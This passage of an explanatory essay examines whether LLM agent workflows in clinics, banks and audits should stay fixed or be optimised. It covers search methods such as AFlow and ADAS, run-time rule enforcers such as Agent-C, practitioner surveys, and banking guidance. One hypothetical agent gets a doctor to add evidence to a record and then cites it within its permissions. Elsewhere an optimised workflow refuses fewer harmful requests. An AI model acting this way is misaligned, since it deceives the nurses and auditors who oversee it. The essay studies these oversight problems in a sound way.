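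If the final text of the annex is softened to admit LLMs to critical work but keeps its provisions on change, manufacturers will have to assess each new prompt under those provisions, which could make prompts more closely controlled in practice. For algorithms that update themselves, IFPMA suggests reducing the burden by agreeing a plan with the regulator in advance that sets the performance an updated version must reach. Such a plan might also cover prompt optimisation, though the idea is not limited to prompts.

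### Models the user cannot freeze

An organisation can keep its own prompts unchanged, but often it doesn't control the model. Drapeau warns that a provider hosting the model can change the weights, safety layers and system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany each request) on its own schedule. If nobody at the organisation knows about a change, its change-control procedure never starts. EMA asked its workshop how manufacturers that buy AI through the cloud can still see changes and keep the ability to audit.

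Some providers offer dated versions of a model that are meant to stay the same, and a contract can require notice of changes. A user can also rerun a fixed set of cases regularly to catch unannounced changes. Suppose a clinic keeps 100 cases that the approved system always decided correctly, and an unannounced update makes it wrong on 2% of such cases. The chance that at least one of the 100 now fails is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the update makes it wrong on only one case in 1,000, the chance is about 10%.

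Even a failure is hard to interpret, because an LLM can give a different answer when nothing has changed. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a workshop on prompts in software development, says developers still need to define what counts as a regression, meaning a loss of behaviour that used to work, when some variation is normal.

If an organisation runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, the provider cannot withdraw the model or change it without the organisation knowing. The organisation then has to maintain and secure the system itself, and it may have to give up a better hosted model.

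Providers also retire old versions. If a clinic's model is due to be retired in June, the clinic must validate a replacement before then or stop using the workflow. Upgrades can break agents that worked before, and prompts written for the old model may work poorly with the new one, so refusing to change them could make the system worse. A clinic following the strict view can at most hold everything constant between approved releases and test the new model and prompts together before each one. Drapeau would also have the clinic reassess the people who check the outputs, because a nurse who has learned to spot one version's mistakes may miss those of the next.

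## The case for letting the structure change under control

A clinic that keeps everything fixed between approved releases still has to design the next release. Some developers would use an optimiser to search among possible structures before approval. Experts would then validate the best one, which would stay unchanged once approved. Other developers would let agents choose their own steps on each case, while separate software blocks any action that breaks a rule.

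### How AFlow searches for a workflow

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) represents a workflow as a short computer program. Its steps are calls to a model, and ordinary code determines which step runs next. It uses code because a plain graph has no natural way to express a condition or a loop. The search keeps the model, its output format and the randomness of its answers fixed. It can change the prompts and the code that joins the steps, and it can insert ready-made groups of steps called operators, such as one that reviews an answer and revises it.

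AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, which explores a branching set of options and spends more effort on the branches that have done well. Each point on AFlow's tree is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit. The search runs as follows:

1. The software sets aside a fifth of the data for the search and keeps the rest for a final test. It runs a blank workflow five times on the search portion and keeps the problems on which the scores varied most.
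2. It picks a workflow to edit, drawing at random from the best ones so far and the original blank one, with better odds for higher scores.
3. An LLM reads that workflow's code, the history of earlier edits to it and a log of its answers. It then makes one change, such as adding an operator or rewording a prompt.
4. The software runs the new workflow five times on the search problems and averages the scores.
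5. It records the edit and whether the edit helped, and attaches the record to the parent workflow. The LLM sees that record the next time the parent comes up.
6. The cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds, or stops early if the best scores no longer improve.

The draw in step 2 follows a formula:

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

n is the number of workflows in the draw, sᵢ is the score of workflow i and s_max is the best score. λ, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.2, is the share of the draw made without regard to scores. α, set at 0.4, controls how much scores affect the rest. If three workflows score 80, 78 and 70 points, their chances of being chosen are about 61%, 31% and 8%. Even the weakest can be chosen, which helps the search leave a dead end.

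The search on a set of school mathematics problems began with a single step that had no prompt. Adding operators raised accuracy in rounds 2 and 3, and better prompts raised it in rounds 8 and 10. In round 5 the LLM added a review step that rewrote finished answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. A designer who assumed that an extra check always helps might have kept that step.

The computing cost is small. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports a cost of about $44 for one AFlow search with the recommended 20 rounds.

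### How GPTSwarm and ADAS differ

GPTSwarm is slightly older and searches a much narrower space. Zhuge, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSwarm*, start with a given set of agents and a list of links that might connect them. Each possible link has a probability of appearing in the graph. In the original method that probability starts at 0.5, according to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). The software draws several graphs at random, leaves out any link that would create a loop, and runs each graph on a test question. It then raises the probability of links that appeared in successful graphs, using a standard reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE:

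θ ← θ + (η/M) · Σ u(Gᵢ) · ∇ log p(Gᵢ)

θ (theta) is the vector of link probabilities, M is the number of graphs drawn, u is a graph's score and η (eta) is the step size. For a single link at θ = 0.5, the last term is +2 if the graph includes the link and −2 if it doesn't. Say the software draws four graphs. Both graphs with the link answer correctly, and so does one of the two without it. The average is (2 + 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5, so with a step size of 0.1 the link's probability rises to 0.55. After many such rounds most links have a probability close to 0 or 1. GPTSwarm can also tune prompts, but does so separately.

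Zhuge and colleagues tested the method on groups in which half the agents deliberately gave wrong answers. The search weakened the links from those agents until the group did about as well as one honest agent. So structural search can remove harmful steps as well as useful ones. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025) later found that this kind of search was better at removing links from a densely connected graph than at raising scores. Such pruning is a reason for caution in high-stakes work, because a link that matters in one case in a thousand looks redundant on most test sets.

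*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) goes furthest in the other direction. In its method, usually called ADAS, an LLM writes entire agents as programs, so the search can in principle reach any design a programmer could write. The LLM reads an archive of earlier designs and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new. The software then tests the agent and adds it to the archive, even if it scores badly. In one run of 25 rounds on visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12, none of which had scored especially well when it first appeared.

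| Method | What the search can change | Where the next candidate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| GPTSwarm | Optional links between given agents | Random draws from learned probabilities |
| AFlow | Prompts, operators and the code joining the steps | One edit to an earlier workflow |
| ADAS | Anything a program can express | A new program written after reading the archive |

A wider search also leaves more for experts to review. A GPTSwarm result is a list of links that a compliance officer can read in a minute. The other two methods produce code. Hu and colleagues argue that the readability of code helps with debugging and safety, but a nurse or an auditor would need a programmer's help to approve the code.

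### Recent methods that restrict the search

Some 2026 methods limit what the optimiser may propose. *Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (Nair, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SWORD, which builds workflows that predict user behaviour, such as the star rating a customer will give. Each workflow must have two to eight agents drawn from eight fixed roles, such as analyser, critic and validator, with one entry point, one exit and no loops. The software checks these conditions before it accepts a candidate, and replaces an invalid proposal with a small variation on an existing workflow. A search needs 30 labelled examples and costs $4 to $6 per dataset.

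SWORD limits the form of the workflow, not what it must accomplish. A two-agent workflow with no validator satisfies all of its limits, so a clinic that wanted to keep a nurse's approval step would have to add its own rule.

Nair and colleagues also found that the workflow that scores best with generic prompts may not be the best once the prompts have improved, which they call "workflow rank inversion". They criticise Hong and colleagues' method because it chooses the workflow only once, at the start. If the effect is common, an organisation that tunes prompts inside an approved graph may be tuning them for a graph that is no longer the best choice. The evidence comes from predicting ratings and predicting mask-wearing in an epidemic, so it is a weak guide to how often this happens in auditing or medicine.

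*HierFlow* (2026) divides the search into two levels. The upper level splits the task into subtasks, and the lower level searches for a small workflow for each one. Each lower-level search has fewer options because it covers only one subtask. HierFlow can revise both levels, but an organisation could let its experts define the subtasks and restrict the software to the lower level.

### A constrained search on the insurance workflow

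A simple rule can exclude most of the possible structures for the insurance workflow. Its four steps, in their fixed order, have six possible forward links, which allow 2⁶ = 64 graphs. If the clinic makes the three links in the original chain mandatory, only the other three are optional, which leaves 2³ = 8 graphs.

| Optional link | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Coverage lookup to risk identification (v₁, v₃) | The risk agent sees the policy's conditions directly |
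| Coverage lookup to human approval (v₁, v₄) | The nurse sees the policy's conditions directly |
| Necessity review to human approval (v₂, v₄) | The nurse sees the necessity agent's reasoning |

All eight graphs send every request through all four steps, so the search cannot remove the nurse's step to save money. It might still leave out a helpful link or give the nurse more to read than is useful.

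The clinic could test all eight graphs, but software alone could not score them. Two of the optional links end at the nurse and don't affect the agents, so rerunning old requests would test only two arrangements of agents, with and without the link from coverage to risk. To find out whether the other two links help, the clinic would need nurses to review requests with and without the extra information. An LLM could stand in for the nurse during the search, but the score would then reflect the LLM's judgement.

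The mandatory chain also leaves several rules for people to write:

- A person must make the decision at the approval step, and a refusal must stop the request. On the graph this step is only a point, and an optimiser that edits code could put a model call there and label it "approval".
- Nothing may reach the insurer before the nurse signs. The links show what passes between the four steps, but not which of them can send a request outside the clinic.
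- The nurse must see the patient's name and date of birth as they appear in the medical record. A link guarantees that one step's output reaches another, but not what the output contains.
- The clinic has to specify which node settings the search may change. AFlow, for example, edits prompts along with the structure.
- Some errors, such as sending another patient's record, should disqualify a candidate whatever its average score.

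### Validating only the winner

The winner of a search usually looks better than it is. Suppose each of the eight graphs decides 90% of requests correctly, and the clinic tests each on 100 requests. If their errors are independent, the best of the eight will score about 94% on average, purely by chance. On 100 new requests, the same graph would be expected to score 90%. Real candidates tend to fail on the same difficult requests, which makes the effect smaller but rarely eliminates it.

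Fresh cases solve this problem, and researchers who build optimisers generally set some aside. *FLOWBOT* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) alternates between editing a workflow's structure and editing its prompts, picks the winner on one set of cases, and then runs it on another. Hu and colleagues used 20 puzzles for the search and 60 for testing, but they ran every agent they discovered on the 60. That is a reasonable way to track a search's progress, but if a clinic used those results to choose its workflow, the test cases would become part of the search.

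Most of the saving comes from validating only one candidate. Meeting the 1% standard takes 299 error-free cases. At 15 minutes a case, an expert needs about 75 hours to check one workflow and nearly 600 hours to check all eight. The search costs little by comparison. Yu and colleagues spent about $48 across six benchmarks to reach their best workflows, compared with $131 for AFlow. But software can mark the answers on those benchmarks. Where experts have to judge each output, the search takes their time too.

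If the winner fails, the clinic can't simply test the runner-up on the same 299 cases, because it has seen how the winner performed on them and may use that to choose or adjust the next candidate. Even with new cases each time, every attempt gives a bad workflow another chance to pass by luck.

The new cases also have to test behaviour that the search score did not measure. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the best-scoring AFlow workflow refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, and new ordinary programming tasks would not have revealed the drop.

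A workflow found by search and approved for one model may not be the best one for that model's replacement. Zhang and colleagues used AFlow to find one workflow for programming tasks with DeepSeek-V2.5 and another with GPT-4o-mini. When both ran on GPT-4o-mini, the workflow found with DeepSeek solved 90.8% of the tasks and the other solved 94.7%. The gap is about five of 131 tasks, which is weak evidence on its own. Still, a clinic whose supplier retires a model may have to repeat the search as well as the validation.

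### Letting agents choose their steps

Once experts approve a workflow found by a search, it is fixed, and it can handle an unusual case only if its design allows for one. *TROVE* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a test that requires combining facts from several documents. An AFlow workflow drafted an answer, reviewed it and then formatted it. The review found that the draft lacked evidence, but only the formatting step remained, so the workflow delivered the faulty answer and scored zero.

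TROVE plans a short route but commits to one step at a time. After each step, it can keep the rest of the route, insert a step or replace all the remaining steps. In one example, it inserted a revision step and then stopped with a correct answer. Across six benchmarks and three models, TROVE scored higher than AFlow in 16 of 18 comparisons and finished sooner in 16. It lost on programming and mathematics tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Its available steps and its records of which step tends to help after which outcome don't change during use, so experts could still review both in advance.

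A developer could have prevented the failure in the example by adding one branch that sends a weak draft back for revision. But if ten things can each go wrong or not in a request, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and experts who approve every route in advance have to consider how the branches interact.

Cases that nobody foresaw are the more serious problem. A patient might change insurer after the coverage lookup but before the nurse's review. The necessity agent will then have compared the medical record with the wrong policy, but the fixed chain still sends the result to the nurse. An agent that can choose its next step could notice the new policy number and repeat the lookup. Supporters of run-time choice therefore prefer to set rules that every route must satisfy, such as "no request leaves without a nurse's signature", and let the agent find the route.

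### How software checks a rule before an action

Software has to check such rules before every action, not only before the workflow starts. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) points out that each step can change the remaining budget, the approvals given and the evidence available.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that does this for tool calls. One of its rules, for an online shop, requires an agent to identify a customer before opening an order. The agent must already have searched successfully for the customer's email address, and the order must exist and belong to that customer.

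The clinic's rule about the nurse's signature has the same form:

∀t [ Tₜ = submit(r) ⇒ ∃t′ < t ( Tₜ′ = approve(r′) ∧ r′ = r ) ]

The agent may submit request r at time t only if a nurse approved the same request at an earlier time t′. Without the condition r′ = r, approval of one patient's request would allow the agent to submit another's. If r also identifies the version of the request, the agent can't edit the request after the nurse approves it.

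Suppose the agent tries to submit a request straight after the risk check. Agent-C would handle the attempt like this:

1. It reads the proposed call before anything happens.
2. It looks up any facts the rule needs, such as the current version of the request.
3. It adds the call to the record of the run so far and passes the record and the rule to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true.
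4. The solver finds no earlier approval, so Agent-C discards the call and the model has to generate another.
5. If the model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C stops after a set number of attempts and returns an error message to the agent.

Kamath and colleagues tested the system on 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks, in which an LLM played the customer. They wrote the rules themselves, based on the written policies for those tasks.

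| Model | Followed the rules, alone | Followed the rules, with Agent-C | Completed the task within the rules, alone | Completed the task within the rules, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C never carries out a call that breaks a rule. They depend on the rules being right and on the software having accurate facts. The completion rates are more informative. They rose slightly, so blocking forbidden calls didn't leave the agents stuck. But about 25% of the tasks still failed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 29% with GPT-5, so an agent can obey every rule and still fail the task. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may break fewer rules without Agent-C.

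Blocking works well for rules about what must happen before an action, but it is less useful for rules about what must happen afterwards, such as a duty to send an explanation to every patient whose request the nurse declines. No single action breaks that rule, so there is nothing to block. If the agent tries to finish without sending the explanation, Agent-C can end the session with an error, but a person may then have to send it.

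Other systems use similar checks. In *AgentSpec* (2025), a rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person to inspect the action. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) expresses an approval gate as a single line that denies any protected call without an approval. Its system, FORGE, also tracks which documents and messages may have influenced each action. A clinic could use this to block any request that draws on a record with another patient's number. If the records carry the right numbers, that rule would catch all of the roughly 40 wrong-record requests a year that the nurse otherwise has to spot. A fixed workflow could run the same check as an ordinary step, so this supports enforced rules but not necessarily run-time choice.

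### Cases the rules don't cover

Somebody has to think of each rule. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits. The clinic's agent might have permission to read records, message doctors and prepare requests. It could find no evidence of physiotherapy in a patient's record, ask the doctor to add a line about it, and then cite that line as proof. It would have permission for each action and break no ordering rule, and the nurse would see a complete file.

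One answer is to refuse or ask a person whenever no rule applies. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents stay within what a user has authorised, includes a defence in which an LLM writes one rule for every available tool. If a rule is missing or malformed, the agent needs the user's confirmation before it can use that tool. This covers tools that nobody considered, but not harmful combinations of permitted actions. The LLM can also write a rule that is complete and well formed but wrong.

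Run-time choice also makes approval harder. In Yue and colleagues' terms, experts who approve a fixed workflow's template also approve every run graph it allows. When agents choose their own steps, the experts approve a set of tools and rules, and the agents may produce run graphs nobody has seen.

Testing the whole system on 299 cases still measures its overall error rate, but gives less evidence about each route when there are many. In the four-step chain, all 299 cases take the same route. If an agent spreads them evenly over 50 routes, each route gets about six. A route the agent takes once in 1,000 cases probably won't appear in the test.

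The clinic could have someone review every run that follows an unfamiliar sequence of steps. If 2% of its 40,000 requests a year needed review, that would be 800 reviews, or 200 hours at 15 minutes each. This workload is manageable, but the reviewer would be judging a new procedure each time, possibly while a patient waits for a scan.

More rules would reduce the number of unfamiliar routes, but also the agent's freedom. Four steps that each happen once can run in 24 orders. If the nurse must come last, six remain. If the coverage lookup must also come before the necessity review, three remain. If the necessity review must also come before the risk check, only one remains. The agent could still repeat a step when a patient changes insurer, but otherwise the clinic would be back to its original chain.

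*STAGE* (2026) combines the two approaches and tests the combined system on banking workflows. Software follows a fixed graph of the policy, gives an agent one limited task at a time and checks the result. It then moves to the next step along a route the developers declared in advance. The agent has some choice in how it does each task but cannot choose which task comes next.

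## Whether regulation or reliability keeps workflows fixed in practice

Hong and colleagues attribute fixed workflows to compliance and auditability. Developers may instead set the steps in advance because agents make too many mistakes when they choose their own. If rules are the main cause, fixed workflows should be most common in regulated work, and better models should change little. If mistakes are the main cause, fixed workflows should also appear in unregulated work, and should loosen as models improve.

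Pan and colleagues gathered evidence relevant to both explanations between April and November 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They interviewed 20 teams with agents in use, 14 in full production and six in final pilots. They also surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies by question.

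### How companies build the agents they deploy

| Finding | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Used a predefined workflow | 16 of 20 | Interviewed teams |
| Ran at most about ten steps before a person stepped in | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Ran fewer than five steps before a person stepped in | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| Wrote prompts by hand, with or without help from an LLM | 79% | 53 survey answers |
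| Used a prompt optimiser | 9% | 53 survey answers |
| Ranked core technical performance as the top challenge | 38% | 29 survey answers |
| Ranked compliance and user trust as the top challenge | 17% | 29 survey answers |
| Ranked transparency and governance as the top challenge | 3% | 29 survey answers |

The interviewed teams mostly gave reliability as their reason for predefining workflows. They wanted to control what the agent did and keep human experts involved. Pan and colleagues also observe that companies were adapting existing business processes. A clinic whose staff have always looked up coverage before reviewing medical necessity will probably have its agents work in the same order, whether or not a rule requires it.

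Fixed workflows extend well beyond regulated work. The study lists its 20 teams' cases in 17 entries, because the researchers merged similar ones. Nine entries involve software development or related business operations, such as speeding up database queries, completing code and diagnosing outages. Only four teams had no predefined workflow, so at least five of those nine entries must include a team that had one. Regulators are unlikely to require an approved order of steps for most of this work, although they can also supervise a bank's internal software.

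The one team that let its agents explore freely was moving code to a new version of Spark, a data-processing system. Automated tests checked the results before anything reached live systems. That fits the reliability explanation, since the team gave its agents freedom where software could easily catch mistakes. But code migration is also lightly regulated, so this case can't be used to tell the two explanations apart.

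Two of the figures are weaker evidence for fixed workflows than they appear. The 68% measures how often people step in, not who sets the order of steps, so an agent could choose each of its ten steps freely and still count towards it. A predefined workflow may also change often. Pan and colleagues don't report whether experts had to approve the steps or how many times a team revised them between releases, so their study doesn't test the claim by Hong and colleagues that high-stakes workflows are rarely modified.

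The compliance explanation accounts less well for the low use of prompt optimisers. If a ban on structural changes were the only obstacle to automatic optimisation, more teams should have tried automatic prompt tuning, which Hong and colleagues regard as the main option left. Only one of the 20 interviewed teams had explored it. The others wanted methods they could control, understand and revise quickly.

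Many teams also lacked a score for an optimiser to raise. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system in use. Such a team can't easily run either kind of search, even if the rules allow it.

### Compliance in the ranking of challenges

Reliability seems to be a bigger challenge than regulation in the ranking, but only 29 people answered the question. Eleven ranked core technical performance first, and five ranked compliance and user trust first. If respondents were equally likely to choose either, a split at least this uneven would occur about 21% of the time.

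The categories also don't clearly separate regulation from reliability. Pan and colleagues group regulatory compliance with privacy and users' trust, but they place the record-keeping needed for audits under "data and model integrity" and testing before deployment under "system integration and validation". Someone worried about audit trails or revalidation could have chosen either of those two categories, which account for 12 of the 29 first choices. Adding compliance and governance brings the total to 18. Core technical performance is also broad, since it covers speed, computing resources and growth in users as well as reliability.

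Even a decisive ranking of developers' problems wouldn't explain why a team fixed its workflow. Suppose a clinic adds a nurse's approval step because its compliance office demands one. The step satisfies the office, so the developers no longer think of compliance as a challenge. If asked to rank their problems, they name the agents' mistakes, even though the step exists because of compliance.

Rules can also keep a system out of the survey, because a company barred from using an LLM for a task has no deployed agent to describe. The draft European annex on AI in medicines manufacturing, for example, would exclude LLMs from critical work. A study of deployed systems will therefore tend to miss the places where regulation matters most.

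The interviews were also only with software and machine-learning engineers, and most survey respondents who gave their role had technical jobs. A compliance officer at the same company might describe the same workflow differently. The study did include regulated companies, since 44% of the 69 deployed systems with a stated field served finance or banking, but it doesn't give the fields of the 29 people who ranked the challenges.

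The interviews are better evidence of motive, and regulation comes up in them. Some teams ran open models on their own computers because rules prevented them from sharing sensitive data. Company security policies barred some outside software libraries. In five of the listed cases, security and compliance requirements made it harder to connect agents to older systems, which limited what the agents could do or where the company could use them. These constraints concern data, software and access, and none is reported to forbid changing the order of steps.

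The health-insurance team, which works in one of the most heavily regulated fields in the study, is not among those five. Pan and colleagues list it among the teams that relied on expert review because their tests didn't yet cover enough cases. The team used contracts that forbid model providers from training on its data to protect the privacy of medical records.

Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional networks and expanded from there. Company policy determined who could accept, and most interviewed teams were in the Americas, with a few in Europe. The researchers advise treating the results as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The figure of 16 in 20 is therefore a poor guide to the share of all companies that use predefined workflows.

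### When a model upgrade breaks a workflow

Some teams keep parts of their systems unchanged for technical rather than regulatory reasons. Pan and colleagues found that a team's prompts, tests and surrounding code come to depend on one model's behaviour. A newer model can then break the workflow even if it is more capable. One team, whose agents assist with software development from start to finish, had to keep older models running alongside newer ones.

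The insurance workflow could fail in the same way. Suppose the clinic's software reads the first word of the necessity agent's reply as its verdict. The old model always begins with "met" or "unmet". The new one judges medical records more accurately but begins with a sentence of explanation, so the software can't find a verdict.

The same concern discourages teams from fine-tuning, or training a model further on a company's own examples. Fourteen of the 20 teams did not fine-tune their models. Teams said a fine-tuned model needs costly retraining when the underlying model changes, whereas a prompt is easier to carry over to the new model.

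This experience gives developers a reason to be wary of changing anything that works, including the order of steps. It also complicates the case for fixing only the structure, because the software-development team needed the old model as well as the old workflow. That fits better with the stricter view that an organisation should also hold the prompts and model constant.

If workflows stay fixed because models are unreliable, teams should loosen them as models improve. Ten of the interviewed teams said they used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and developers have released much stronger models since. Some of those teams may now give their agents more freedom, but the data end in November 2025 and can't show whether they do.

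### The citations behind the compliance claim

To support their explanation, Hong and colleagues cite four works for the claim that many workflows in use, such as medical procedures and financial auditing, have passed expert and compliance review, and three for the claim that high-stakes applications need expert-validated topologies. A description of a system in use whose structure the organisation could not change would strongly support the explanation, but none of the seven works appears to provide one.

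In *MedReason*, one of the medical citations, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a set of 32,682 medical questions and answers with step-by-step explanations. They traced links between diseases and symptoms in a graph of medical knowledge, had an LLM write explanations based on those links, and used the results to fine-tune small models. Doctors checked a sample of the explanations. The graph connects medical facts rather than agents, and the researchers did not deploy a workflow.

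Two other citations concern AI governance in healthcare. Bodnari and Travis (2025), in *Scaling enterprise AI in healthcare*, discuss how healthcare organisations can manage the risks of AI. Their abstract mentions neither agent workflows nor limits on changing them.

*A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to supporting the claim. It describes how a large American health system reviews AI tools before and during use. Each tool has a "business owner", who must regularly confirm that, among other things, the data and related workflows "have not substantially changed". The surrounding workflow also affects a tool's risk rating. If a tool's possible harms are more than minor but a human check adequately controls them, reviewers can rate it moderate risk, provided nothing else in the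 review indicates high risk. Without that check, they would rate it high risk, and a governance committee would have to decide whether to allow it.

Under such a system, a clinic that removed the nurse's approval could no longer give the confirmation honestly, and would presumably need a new review. This is good evidence that some structural changes create extra work. But Wells and colleagues describe a review process for AI tools in general, rather than an agent workflow that nobody may alter. The confirmation also covers changes to the data, the intended use and the expected benefits, so it isn't specific to structure. The health system had also put about half of the tools it reviewed in the low-risk category, which requires only a short screening.

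The financial citation, by contrast, describes a workflow that is not fully fixed. *FinRobot* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source platform for financial analysis and demonstrates it on forecasting share prices and writing company reports, neither of which is an audit. A coordinating agent ranks the available agents by performance and relevance and sends each task to the highest-ranked one, whereas a fixed workflow would normally assign the agent in advance.

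Two of the works on standard operating procedures also favour flexibility. One is *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which guides an agent through a written procedure by turning it into a graph of conditions and actions. Ye and colleagues designed the method partly because they considered it impractical to write each procedure into an agent's code when procedures differ between companies and are "constantly evolving". That contradicts the idea that such workflows rarely change, although they don't measure how often companies revise them.

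In *Flow-of-Action*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2025) use procedures to help agents find the cause of faults in online services, and tested their system on a simulated online shop. They put the recommended sequence in the agents' prompts and state that they "do not enforce strict workflow constraints". If no existing procedure fits a fault, an LLM writes a new one.

In the remaining citation, *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) agree with Hong and colleagues that following procedures matters, and call strict adherence a critical requirement for industrial automation. But *SOP-Bench* only tests whether agents can follow a procedure, and doesn't examine whether a company could change one. Amazon staff built the test using procedures and data that an LLM generated and people checked.

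Nandi and colleagues also reproduce a real patient-registration procedure from a Texas health centre, which shows that a written procedure can fall well short of fixing a workflow's topology. Two steps tell staff to verify the patient's insurance, without explaining how to do it or why the check appears twice. An experienced clerk may know the reason, but a developer turning the document into a workflow would have to decide whether to include one verification step or two, and either choice could follow the approved text.

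Bai and Shi (2026) write in *MAS-PromptBench*, a study of when prompt optimisation helps, that many real deployments rule out changes to the topology for reasons of safety, compliance or auditability, but they cite only Hong and colleagues for this. That repeats the claim without confirming it. The claim could still be true, but it is hard to source because companies rarely publish the details of their internal approvals.

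Bai and Shi also give a more ordinary reason, which is that people who work on these systems often inherit a set-up and want to improve it without redesigning it. Their workflow is then fixed in practice, whatever the rules allow.

### A workflow at a financial software company

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* does give compliance as the reason for fixing the steps. All six authors work at Zafin, a Toronto company that makes software for banks, and the paper describes Zafin's own product, AIOS. They consider it unacceptable in a regulated setting to rely on an LLM to enforce a process, because an LLM's behaviour varies.

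Zafin used AIOS to add features to two of its own programs, one that calculates prices for banking products and another that helps bankers negotiate deals. The order of steps and the position of the approval gates are fixed. Within a step, an agent chooses its own approach but must produce the evidence that the step requires. If something is ambiguous, the agent can ask a question, and the work pauses until a person answers.

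The company reports that this reduced effort by 38% on the pricing program and 76% on the negotiation program, across 49 requests for new features. Developers and their supervisors estimated how long the same work would have taken without AIOS, and no comparison group did it by hand. Zafin also didn't compare its fixed order of steps with a freer one, so the savings don't show whether fixing it helped. The case concerns software development at a supplier to banks, not decisions about a bank's customers.

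Even so, Zafin's workflow can change. Staff can configure its steps, and AIOS keeps earlier versions so that a reviewer can see which one applied to a given piece of work. Shanghooshabad's system for managing a bank's agent procedures also allows new versions. Both designs keep an agent to the approved steps during a task but let people revise those steps between tasks. An optimiser could propose such a revision if the revision went through the same review.

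The Zafin account also suggests that regulation and reliability overlap as explanations. A rule may require a check on every case, and a fixed order is an attractive way to comply because the model tends to skip instructions. If agents reliably ran the check every time, a company could meet that requirement without fixing the whole sequence. It would still need to prove afterwards that the check had taken place.

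## What banking and audit rules require when a workflow changes

Hong and colleagues name financial auditing first among the applications they think need an expert-validated topology. In finance, an agent workflow can fall under two separate sets of rules. A bank that uses a workflow to assess loan applications has to manage the risk of wrong answers, and bank supervisors examine how well it does so. An accounting firm that uses one when auditing the bank's annual accounts has to keep a record of the work behind its opinion, and an audit regulator inspects that record. If the bank changes the model in its loan workflow, the rules on audit records don't require it to document the change. The accounting firm would have to consider the new model only if the workflow affected figures in the accounts or the controls over them.

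### Fifteen years of SR 11-7

SR 11-7, the US banking guidance that best fits the idea of costly revalidation, is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011 for the models banks use in tasks such as pricing loans and estimating losses. Banks were to validate a model before using it, validate any material change to it, and review every model at least once a year.

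The annual review took less work than validating a model again. A bank had to check whether the model still worked as intended and whether the existing validation was still sufficient. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that withdrew the 2011 guidance, notes that the agency had already told community banks they did not have to validate models every year.

SR 11-7 also called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people able to get a model changed. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), this depended on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that SR 11-7 suggested linking validators' pay to the quality of their validations.

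The guidance was not formally binding, but the agencies tied parts of it to "supervisory expectations". In Sullivan & Cromwell's view, this left it unclear how the agencies would treat a bank that did not follow the guidance. A compliance office could reasonably have insisted on validating every material change.

SR 11-7 would not have covered every LLM workflow, because its definition of a model allowed qualitative inputs but required a quantitative output. A workflow that estimates a borrower's probability of default would fit that definition, while one that summarises the borrower's documents for a loan officer arguably would not. The guidance applied the same materiality standard to changes in a model's structure as to changes in any other part of it.

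### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to a model | Validate material changes | Timing and depth of validation vary with several factors, including how often and how much the model changes |
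| Regular review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Reviewers | Detailed suggestions for keeping them independent | Expertise, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made |
| Board of directors | Board or its delegates approve the policies and review them every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Force | Non-binding, with references to supervisory expectations | Non-binding, and departing from it will not in itself lead to supervisory criticism |
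| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Under the new approach, the level of oversight depends on how much a model matters to the bank, which the agencies call materiality. They base it on how far the bank's decisions rely on the model's output and what the model is for. A model that sets credit limits across a large loan portfolio needs rigorous oversight. For a model the bank considers immaterial, it may be enough to list it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it matter more.

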